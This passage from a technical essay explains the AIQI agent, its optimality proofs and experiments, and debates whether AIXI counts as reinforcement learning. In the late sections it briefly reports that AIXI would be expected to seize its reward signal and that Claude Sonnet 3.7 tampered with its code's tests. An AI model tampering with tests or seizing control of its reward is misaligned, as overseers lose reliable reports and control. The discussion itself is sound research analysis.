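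Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture ψ, whose components φ give a probability for each possible return after a history and an action. When a return becomes known, Bayes' rule multiplies each component's weight by the probability it gave to that return, then renormalizes the weights. AIQI uses observations and rewards as context for these predictions but doesn't predict them separately.

The estimated action value is the expected discretised return:

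Q̂(h,a) = Σ_z z · ψ(z|h,a)

If ψ gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to returns of 0, 0.5 and 0.75, the estimate is 0.475. With probability 1 − τ, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and otherwise picks an action at random.

Q-learning fails on raw histories because no table entry is used twice. Like AIXI, AIQI avoids this problem because each component φ makes predictions for every history. AIQI also learns from complete H-step returns, while a Q-learning update adds a stored estimate to the next reward.

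Kim and Lee call AIQI model-free because it neither learns probabilities for percepts nor simulates an environment to choose an action. But if the class of predictors is broad enough, some of its programs may simulate an environment internally to predict the return, so "model-free" describes only what the mixture predicts.

### An agent in its own hypothesis class

AIQI's returns depend on its later actions, which depend on its predictor ψ. For ψ to learn the right probabilities, its class of components must include the distribution of returns that AIQI will produce. Self-AIXI has the same problem, since its policy mixture ζ must include its own policy, π_S. We can't solve this by adding π_S to ζ, because that changes ζ, which changes π_S.

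This is a grain-of-truth problem, which first arose in game theory. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who each start with beliefs about the others' strategies and choose the best response. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains these best responses. The class of all computable strategies doesn't obviously work, because a mixture over it might not be computable, and then the best response might not be computable either. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, mention several impossibility results and say that for a long time researchers knew of only small classes that work.

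Their solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the probability that a program gives a certain output. The program may itself query the oracle, which seems to create a paradox. For example, a program could query whether it will output 1 with probability greater than ½, and then do the opposite of the answer. Always answering yes would be wrong because the program would then never output 1, and always answering no would be wrong because it would then always output 1.

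*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that a reflective oracle avoids such paradoxes by answering at random in certain cases. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½. The oracle may give either answer at that probability, so there is no contradiction.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) considers the class of all environments that a program with access to the oracle can compute. The oracle also assigns any missing probability, so the probabilities sum to one. The Bayesian mixture of these environments then belongs to the class too.

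Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of policies that contains every computable policy and, for every reasonable prior over the class, a Bayes-optimal policy. They use this class to construct a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. Catt and colleagues had left that construction for future work.

Kim and Lee include in AIQI all return-predictors that a program with the oracle can approximate to any chosen precision. If the environment can also be approximated this way, so can AIQI's policy, and therefore the distribution of its returns. AIQI must be able to break ties between actions at random, because the oracle may answer at random when two values are equal.

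A limit-computable reflective oracle exists, though the agents are still not computable in the ordinary sense. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts limit-computability as an advantage of a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, since nobody has shown that AIXI itself is limit-computable. It also acknowledges that this version still assumes unlimited computation.

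### Random actions in place of the assumption

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal. In every environment ν of the class, with probability 1, the gap V_ν* − V_ν^π along the agent's own history eventually stays below any number greater than ε. The predictors must have a grain of truth, and the settings must satisfy

τ ≤ ε(1 − γ)/10

M ≥ 10/(ε(1 − γ))

γ^H ≤ ε(1 − γ)/10

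N ≥ H + log_γ(ε/5)

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, AIQI may choose actions at random in at most 0.1% of cycles and needs at least 1,000 levels of return. The smallest possible H is 66, and the smallest N is then 104, so the agent needs at least 104 predictors.

As for Self-AIXI, the proof begins with predictions that converge along the agent's actual history. It then supposes that the agent follows some other policy for the next N − H cycles. AIQI could follow any such path by chance, because it gives every action a probability of at least τ divided by the number of actions. If its predictions were badly wrong on one of these paths, they would also be measurably wrong on average. They must therefore become accurate on these paths too, so the proof needs no separate off-policy condition. This is also why N must be larger than H.

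Kim and Lee then apply Bellman's equation repeatedly. For a suitable choice of action, the current gap is at most the one-step gap plus γ times the expected gap one cycle later. After N − H + 1 cycles, discounting has made the remaining gap small. Rounding, cutting off the return, random actions, prediction errors and the remaining gap each contribute at most ε/5, so the total is at most ε.

AIQI's policy is random, so Lattimore and Hutter's result that no deterministic policy can meet this criterion for every ε doesn't apply. The proof that AIQI meets the criterion gives no bound on how long AIQI takes to do well. With two actions and the settings above, each step of a path can have a probability as low as 0.0005. Multiplied over 39 steps, these probabilities become so small that the proof requires a prediction error below about 10^−129. AIQI may do well long before its error is that small,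 but the theorem doesn't show this.

The same method works for Self-AIXI if it also takes random actions with a small probability τ. Kim and Lee show that this version is asymptotically ε-optimal without the off-policy condition, as long as ζ includes the agent's policy and ξ includes the true environment. The tolerance ε depends on τ. In "sink or swim", the agent eventually jumps into the water by chance. It then directly compares swimming with sinking and swims, unless it takes another random action.

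AIQI is also asymptotically ε-optimal in any mixture ξ of the environments in the class, so its value in ξ eventually comes within about ε of AIXI's. But the theorem compares the two agents after the same history, which AIQI produced. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the prior for A is 0.05, which is below the threshold of 1/11 for trying R. In environment A, AIXI always takes S and earns 0.5 per cycle. AIQI eventually tries R at random, learns that it pays 1, and mostly takes R from then on. If AIXI took over at that point, it would choose R too, so the theorem holds even though the two agents behave very differently when each acts from the start.

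Random actions are also dangerous, since AIQI would eventually overload and wreck the factory machine. Catt presents a general result that an asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be incapacitated.

The guarantee extends to discounts that shrink at least as fast as a geometric one, but not to quadratic discounting, whose horizon grows without limit. It also covers several interacting AIQI agents, if each has a grain of truth about the environment that the others create for it. They eventually reach an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than ε by changing its policy.

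### Learning from another policy's actions

AIXI can learn from data that another policy produced, and it becomes optimal given those data if any policy would. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail to become optimal in the same situation, because it learns the returns of the policy that generated the data.

They give an example with episodes of H actions, in which only the last action of an episode brings a reward. With H = 2, the rewards might be:

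| First action | Second action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Any other | 0 |
| Any other | Any | 0.3 |

Suppose the data come from a policy that, after taking action 1, takes it again only 15% of the time. Starting with action 1 then earns 0.15 on average, and starting with any other action earns 0.3. AIQI learns these averages and avoids action 1, although taking it twice would earn 1. AIXI learns what each pair of actions leads to, so it finds the best pair.

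Q-learning would also find it if its states recorded the first action. The Q-value for taking action 1 again would approach 1, and the maximum in the update would pass this value back to the first step. AIQI lacks this ability.

The failure occurs if the other policy keeps generating the data. If another policy acts for a finite period and AIQI then takes over, AIQI's original guarantee still applies, because AIQI could have produced the same history by chance.

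### AIQI on three small tasks

For their experiments, Kim and Lee used context tree weighting for the return-predictors and compared the resulting agent, AIQI-CTW, with MC-AIXI-CTW on three of the tasks from 2010. They ran each experiment with eight random seeds and these settings:

| Setting | Biased rock-paper-scissors | Kuhn poker | 4 × 4 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| H and N for AIQI-CTW | 4 | 2 | 12 |
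| Return levels M | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Context depth in bits, both agents | 32 | 42 | 96 |
| Simulations per action, MC-AIXI-CTW | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| Cycles for AIQI-CTW | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Cycles for MC-AIXI-CTW | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

AIQI-CTW chooses an action much faster because it runs no simulations. In the grid, it computes only 52 probabilities, one for each of 13 returns under each of four actions. When Kim and Lee plot average reward against computing time, AIQI-CTW has an advantage in all three tasks.

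The comparison measures performance on a small computing budget. In rock-paper-scissors and the grid, MC-AIXI-CTW ran far fewer simulations per action than it had needed for nearly optimal play in 2010. Its exploration settings were also unfavourable for such short runs. In rock-paper-scissors, the probability of a random action started at 99.9% and shrank by 0.001% of its value per cycle, so it was still about 95% after the 5,000-cycle learning period. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation.

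The experiments don't directly test the optimality theorem either. Kim and Lee set N equal to H and describe the extra cycles between returns as a device for the proof. AIQI-CTW's exploration rate falls to a minimum of 1%, and with M = 9 the rounding error can reach 0.11. For that M, the theorem would give no useful guarantee, since ε would have to be at least 10/(9(1 − γ)), which exceeds 1 for every γ.

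## Why were AIXI and reinforcement learning regarded as distinct?

Researchers seem never to have generally agreed that AIXI and reinforcement learning were separate subjects. AIQI would be hard to classify if they were, because it learns action values, as Q-learning does, but its theory comes from the work on AIXI. Several writers have contrasted AIXI with some part of reinforcement learning, most often its algorithms, and a few have argued for a broader distinction.

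### Who drew a contrast, and with what

Hutter already called AIXI a reinforcement learning agent in 2003. He credited the theory for known environments to a line of books from von Neumann and Morgenstern through Bellman to Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. But he contrasted AIXI with the existing algorithms. Besides the faults already mentioned, he said that they learn at a suboptimal rate and can succeed only if the state space is small or generalisation has effectively made it small.

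Hutter calls AIXI a new, implicit "learning" algorithm. The quotation marks are his, and they are appropriate because AIXI learns only through the conditional probabilities of ξ.

Jürgen Schmidhuber worked at the same Swiss institute as Hutter. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) complains that most earlier work kept to very limited settings, such as Markovian environments, in which the best action depends only on the current input. He describes the newer theory as reinforcement learning too, but for very general environments. He suggests that the two literatures had so little contact because most AI researchers ignored theoretical computer science for decades and associated the theory of inductive inference with excessive computation. They preferred methods with weaker foundations that at least seemed feasible.

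More recently, Wyeth and Hutter have called AIXI "the standard approach to general reinforcement learning". They place an agent outside reinforcement learning when it does not maximise rewards, for example when it maximises some other function of its history. On this view, planning in a mixture of environments does not affect whether an agent counts as reinforcement learning.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) do list the two separately in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They compare "Traditional RL" and "Universal AI" as formulations of the agent's problem, and they distinguish them by capacity, without reference to value functions. In traditional reinforcement learning the environment is usually bounded, so a large enough agent can exceed its capacity. In universal AI, both the environment and AIXI are unbounded. Lewandowski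 and colleagues want a third formulation, in which the agent is part of its environment and therefore always smaller.

### Planning against learning

People often say that AIXI plans while reinforcement learning learns. The essay *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022) makes this distinction more precise. Direct optimisation solves each problem when it comes up. Amortised optimisation trains a function in advance, such as a neural network, to map problems to answers, so that each later answer takes a single pass through it. According to the essay, almost all contemporary machine learning is amortised, and people trained in it can find it hard to see that anything else exists.

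AIXI is an extreme case of direct optimisation because it recomputes its whole tree in every cycle. With an amortised method such as a Q-table, the agent instead looks up an entry, a single number that condenses many past rewards.

But the slogan compares only the most conspicuous part of each, AIXI's planning and reinforcement learning's value functions. The essay relates direct and amortised optimisation to model-based and model-free reinforcement learning, so the field includes both. MuZero, for example, searches before every move. AIXI also learns, by updating the weights it gives to environments, and Self-AIXI and AIQI come close to its value in the limit without its search.

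Learning can also produce something that behaves like planning. A reply in the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) describes an agent with two levers, only one of which is currently good. The trainer uses REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm that has no model of the environment. It adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, making an action more likely after it has led to high reward.

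Suppose the policy is a simple network without any input, and it learns to pull the left lever. If the levers then swap roles, it keeps pulling the left one until further training slowly changes its behavior. Now suppose the policy is a recurrent network, which has a memory, and the trainer feeds it the history of rewards. After enough training with swaps, the trainer can freeze its weights. When the levers swap again, the frozen network makes a few wrong pulls, say five, and then abruptly switches levers.

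A Bayesian agent could plausibly switch levers after five pulls without a reward. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the odds that the levers have just been swapped are 1 to 1,000. Each pull without a reward multiplies these odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. After five such pulls the odds are 1,024 to 1,000, and switching becomes the better choice. The network has learned to act as if it had a model and updated it, although REINFORCE has neither a model nor a rule for updating one. Conversely, a simple rule that counts recent failures can replace the network.

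### Nothing in AIXI is reinforced

Another objection, from an informal online exchange about AI safety, is that AIXI merely memorises its inputs and has no parameters to reuse. On this view, AIXI also has no episodes and no boundary between training and deployment, and reward does not strengthen any of its behaviours, so there is no reason to speak of reinforcement.

One participant replied that the programs in AIXI's mixture might have reusable parameters and reinforce behaviour out of sight. They soon withdrew this as nonsense, having confused AIXI with Solomonoff induction, and the objector, who had at first found the reply sensible, admitted to a similar mistake. The programs predict percepts, and expectimax chooses the actions. If a program encourages an action by predicting rewards that don't arrive, AIXI discards it.

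The objection is correct about actions. AIXI gives more weight to environments that predicted the last percept well, and a reward of 0 can be as informative as a reward of 1. Suppose an agent knows that a drawer holds only one coin. AIXI takes the coin and has no reason to open the drawer again. A policy-gradient learner that can't see whether the drawer is empty becomes more likely to open it, because opening it was just rewarded.

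The point about parameters is less convincing. We can write AIXI as a function of its whole history or as an agent that updates a belief state in every cycle, and its actions are the same. MC-AIXI-CTW, the practical approximation, stores counts in its context trees and reuses them in every cycle. The recurrent network with frozen weights also adapts to the levers purely through its history, while no training algorithm is reinforcing anything.

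A participant in the exchange remarked that humans, like AIXI, have no training phase. The objector answered that evolution is our training, a lifetime is our deployment, and the genome holds the reusable parameters. If we accept the analogy, AIXI's prior corresponds to the genome, except that a designer chooses it instead of a selection process shaping it.

The usual definitions of reinforcement learning don't require reinforcement in this sense anyway. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) quotes the definition in Sutton and Barto's textbook, which AIXI fits well: learning "how to map situations to actions so as to maximize a numerical reward signal".

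### Reward as a goal and as a teaching signal

Turner quotes the definition because he thinks it misleads people into concluding that an agent trained by reinforcement learning will aim for reward. He argues that such an agent generally won't. He uses "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward.

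Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, which are mostly about finding and moving rubbish. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it could press the button itself, but its training so far has given it no tendency to act for the sake of the button. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to make this easier to see.

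He also considers the argument that training selects agents for high reward and must therefore produce agents that pursue it. He replies that if the goal in training is always the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Evolution selected our ancestors for genetic fitness, but it didn't make them pursue fitness as such. He is not persuaded by the convergence theorems either, because they assume that the agent tries every action, and a real agent that did so would soon kill itself.

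Turner makes an exception for AIXI, which he calls "explicitly a reward-maximizer". He expects it to seize control of its reward signal unless the reward is something like a constant. But as far as he knows, no real agent trained by reinforcement learning would become AIXI in the limit. In 2023 he added a note that his essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods.

The contrast depends on where the reward enters each algorithm. AIXI has an input channel for reward by definition, as a comment on *AGI will have learnt utility functions* points out. Each environment in the mixture predicts the reward as part of the percept, and expectimax adds up the predictions. In REINFORCE, the reward only has to enter the formula that changes the network's weights, so the network needn't receive the reward as input or predict it.

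AIXI does differ in this way from a simple policy-gradient learner, but not from all reinforcement learning agents. Another reply in *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. In each simulated game, AlphaGo selects moves by their estimated action value plus a bonus for exploration, and it bases the estimates on predicted and simulated results, so it is searching for reward. Search accounts for only part of such an agent's skill, though, since AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero still plays extremely well without it.

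The frozen recurrent network is a harder case for Turner, because his essay covers its training method. The network follows the reward from one lever to the other. Turner accepts that reward can become an agent's target, and denies only that we should expect this by default. Olli Järviniemi praised the essay in a review, which he retracted and later reinstated. He now stresses that it isn't true by definition that a trained model will pursue reward, but that some reward-seeking is very likely. His example is Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model that tampered with the tests for its own code.

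### An action the agent has never tried

To see how much the difference matters in practice, suppose an agent has always taken action S, which gives a reward of 0.5. It has never tried a new action N, which gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The message "N gives a reward of 1" then appears on its screen.

AIXI treats the message as evidence. Suppose its prior probability that N yields a reward of 1 is 0.05. From earlier messages about other things, it has learned that such a message appears with probability 0.9 if its claim is true and 0.01 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability that N yields a reward of 1 rises to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.0095), or about 0.83. N is now worth about 0.83 in the next cycle alone, so AIXI takes it at once.

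Suppose a tabular Q-learner counts only the next reward, so its entries are 0.5 for S and 0 for N. It updates an entry only after taking that action, so the message has no effect. If it picks an action at random in 10% of cycles, it takes N in 5% of all cycles and first tries N after 20 cycles on average. With a step size of 0.5, the first try raises the entry for N to 0.5, equal to the entry for S, and the second raises it to 0.75.

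Making the message part of the state doesn't help. The agent has never been in the state "message on screen", so the entries for both actions are 0 there. It therefore chooses between them arbitrarily, as it would if the message had warned against N.

The policy-gradient learner stores only a tendency to take N. Let p be the probability of N, and θ = ln(p/(1 − p)) the number the learner adjusts. When it takes N and receives reward r, REINFORCE gives

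new θ = θ + α(r − b)(1 − p)

where b is the average reward so far, here 0.5. If p is 0.01, the learner needs 100 cycles on average to try N for the first time. With α = 1, θ then rises by 0.495, and p goes from 1% to about 1.6%.

| Agent | Effect of the message | Chance of taking N next | After the first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Expected reward of N rises from 0.05 to 0.83 | 100% | Knows that N pays 1 and repeats it |
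| Tabular Q-learner | None | 5% | Entry for N rises from 0 to 0.5 |
| Policy-gradient learner | None | 1% | Probability of N rises to 1.6% |

The reply about the levers gives a similar example: if someone tells you that your cheese has moved, you go straight to the new place, but a mouse first has to make a few fruitless trips to the old one. According to the reply, this quick change is the mark of a model-based agent. A reinforcement learning agent whose model covers such messages would therefore take N immediately, as AIXI does.

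Even the policy-gradient learner could react this quickly with a different network and different earlier training. If the recurrent network had been trained with an extra input indicating which lever was rewarded, it would have learned to use this input and could change levers after a swap without a single failed pull. The training algorithm would still change nothing when the message arrived, but the trained policy would respond to it. AIXI's quick reaction also depends on experience. If messages had been only ten times as likely when true as when false, the probability for N would have risen to just 0.34, and AIXI would have stayed with S in its last cycle.

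### What the two sides mean by "reinforcement learning"

Turner reports a disagreement with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, who in a talk had presented trained agents as maximising reward. Turner objected, and Bengio was incredulous. A commenter wondered whether they had misunderstood each other: the training process does look for a policy with as much reward as it can find, but the policy it finds need not be looking for reward. Turner answered that he was fairly sure Bengio had meant the trained policies. But he was also confused about Bengio's overall position, because Bengio's later clarifications seemed inconsistent with the slides. (We have only Turner's account of this.)

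The commenter's distinction is useful even if it doesn't settle that quarrel. The arguments of this section come out differently depending on whether "reinforcement learning" means the problem, the best solution to it, or an algorithm:

| Claim | The problem | The best solution | An algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI plans, reinforcement learning learns | Irrelevant, since any method is allowed | Irrelevant, since only the resulting policy counts | True for Q-learning, false for MuZero |
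| Reinforcement learning reinforces actions, AIXI doesn't | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | True for REINFORCE, not for every model-based method |
| AIXI aims for reward, trained agents don't | Reward is the measure of success for both | The best policy has the highest expected reward by definition | Depends on the algorithm and on the policy it happens to produce |

Turner and Hutter can both be right. Turner is writing about algorithms and the networks they produce, while Hutter is referring to the problem and its best solution when he calls AIXI a reinforcement learning agent.

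### Reinforcement learning without states

The complaint that reinforcement learning is confined to Markovian environments is also weaker now, because part of the field starts from histories, as Hutter did. The motive is mostly continual learning, in which an agent never stops learning. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue that four traditional foundations work against this goal: the MDP, the search for an optimal policy as a finished product, the expected sum of rewards as the measure of success, and test environments that restart after each episode.

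They define an environment as any function from a history and an action to a probability distribution over observations, and an agent as any function from a history to a distribution over actions. These are the same kinds of function as μ and π in AIXI's theory. They still use the word "state", but only for the agent's own summary of its history, which implies nothing about the environment. They also remove the boundary between training and deployment by treating all past experience as training and all future experience as testing, so an agent without a training phase is not unusual.

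Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, use nearly the same definitions. They name Hutter's work as an inspiration and describe a recent trend to move beyond the Markov property. Their definitions don't mention reward, so agent and environment are symmetric, and exchanging actions and observations turns any agent into an environment and vice versa. Hutter noted this symmetry in 2003, and also that reward breaks it. He wanted the asymmetry because humans would be the environment and would decide what counts as good.

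Ordinary experimental work now uses histories too. *On the Interplay Between Sparsity and Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies agents that learn from images, defines the environment over histories. It then assumes that histories can repeat in episodes, and it gives the agent a finite internal state because a full history would need unlimited memory. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed agents should keep learning, instead adopts histories because no history can ever recur.

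The older approach is still common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) introduces the subject through states and the MDP, and mentions policies based on histories as one remedy when the agent can't observe the full state.

Unlike AIXI, Bowling and Elelimy reject the expected sum of rewards as an objective, because nobody can estimate it in a world that never restarts. AIXI doesn't need to estimate it from repeated trials, since it calculates the expectation from ξ. Bowling and Elelimy instead propose "hindsight rationality", which compares the agent's expected discounted return at every point in its life with what it would have expected had it switched to another policy at that point. The agent is hindsight rational for a given set of alternative policies if its average regret relative to each one tends to 0 in every environment.

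AIXI can fail this test. With γ = 0.9 and a prior of 0.05 that the risky action R pays 1, it always takes the safe action S. If R does pay 1, switching to R at any point would earn 0.5 more per cycle, or about 5 more in discounted reward, so the regret never shrinks.

But the test has gaps too. Bowling and Elelimy concede that it can't rank agents, since different agents end up in different situations. As with asymptotic optimality, an agent that wrecks its only machine in the first cycle can still pass, because no other policy could earn any reward afterwards.
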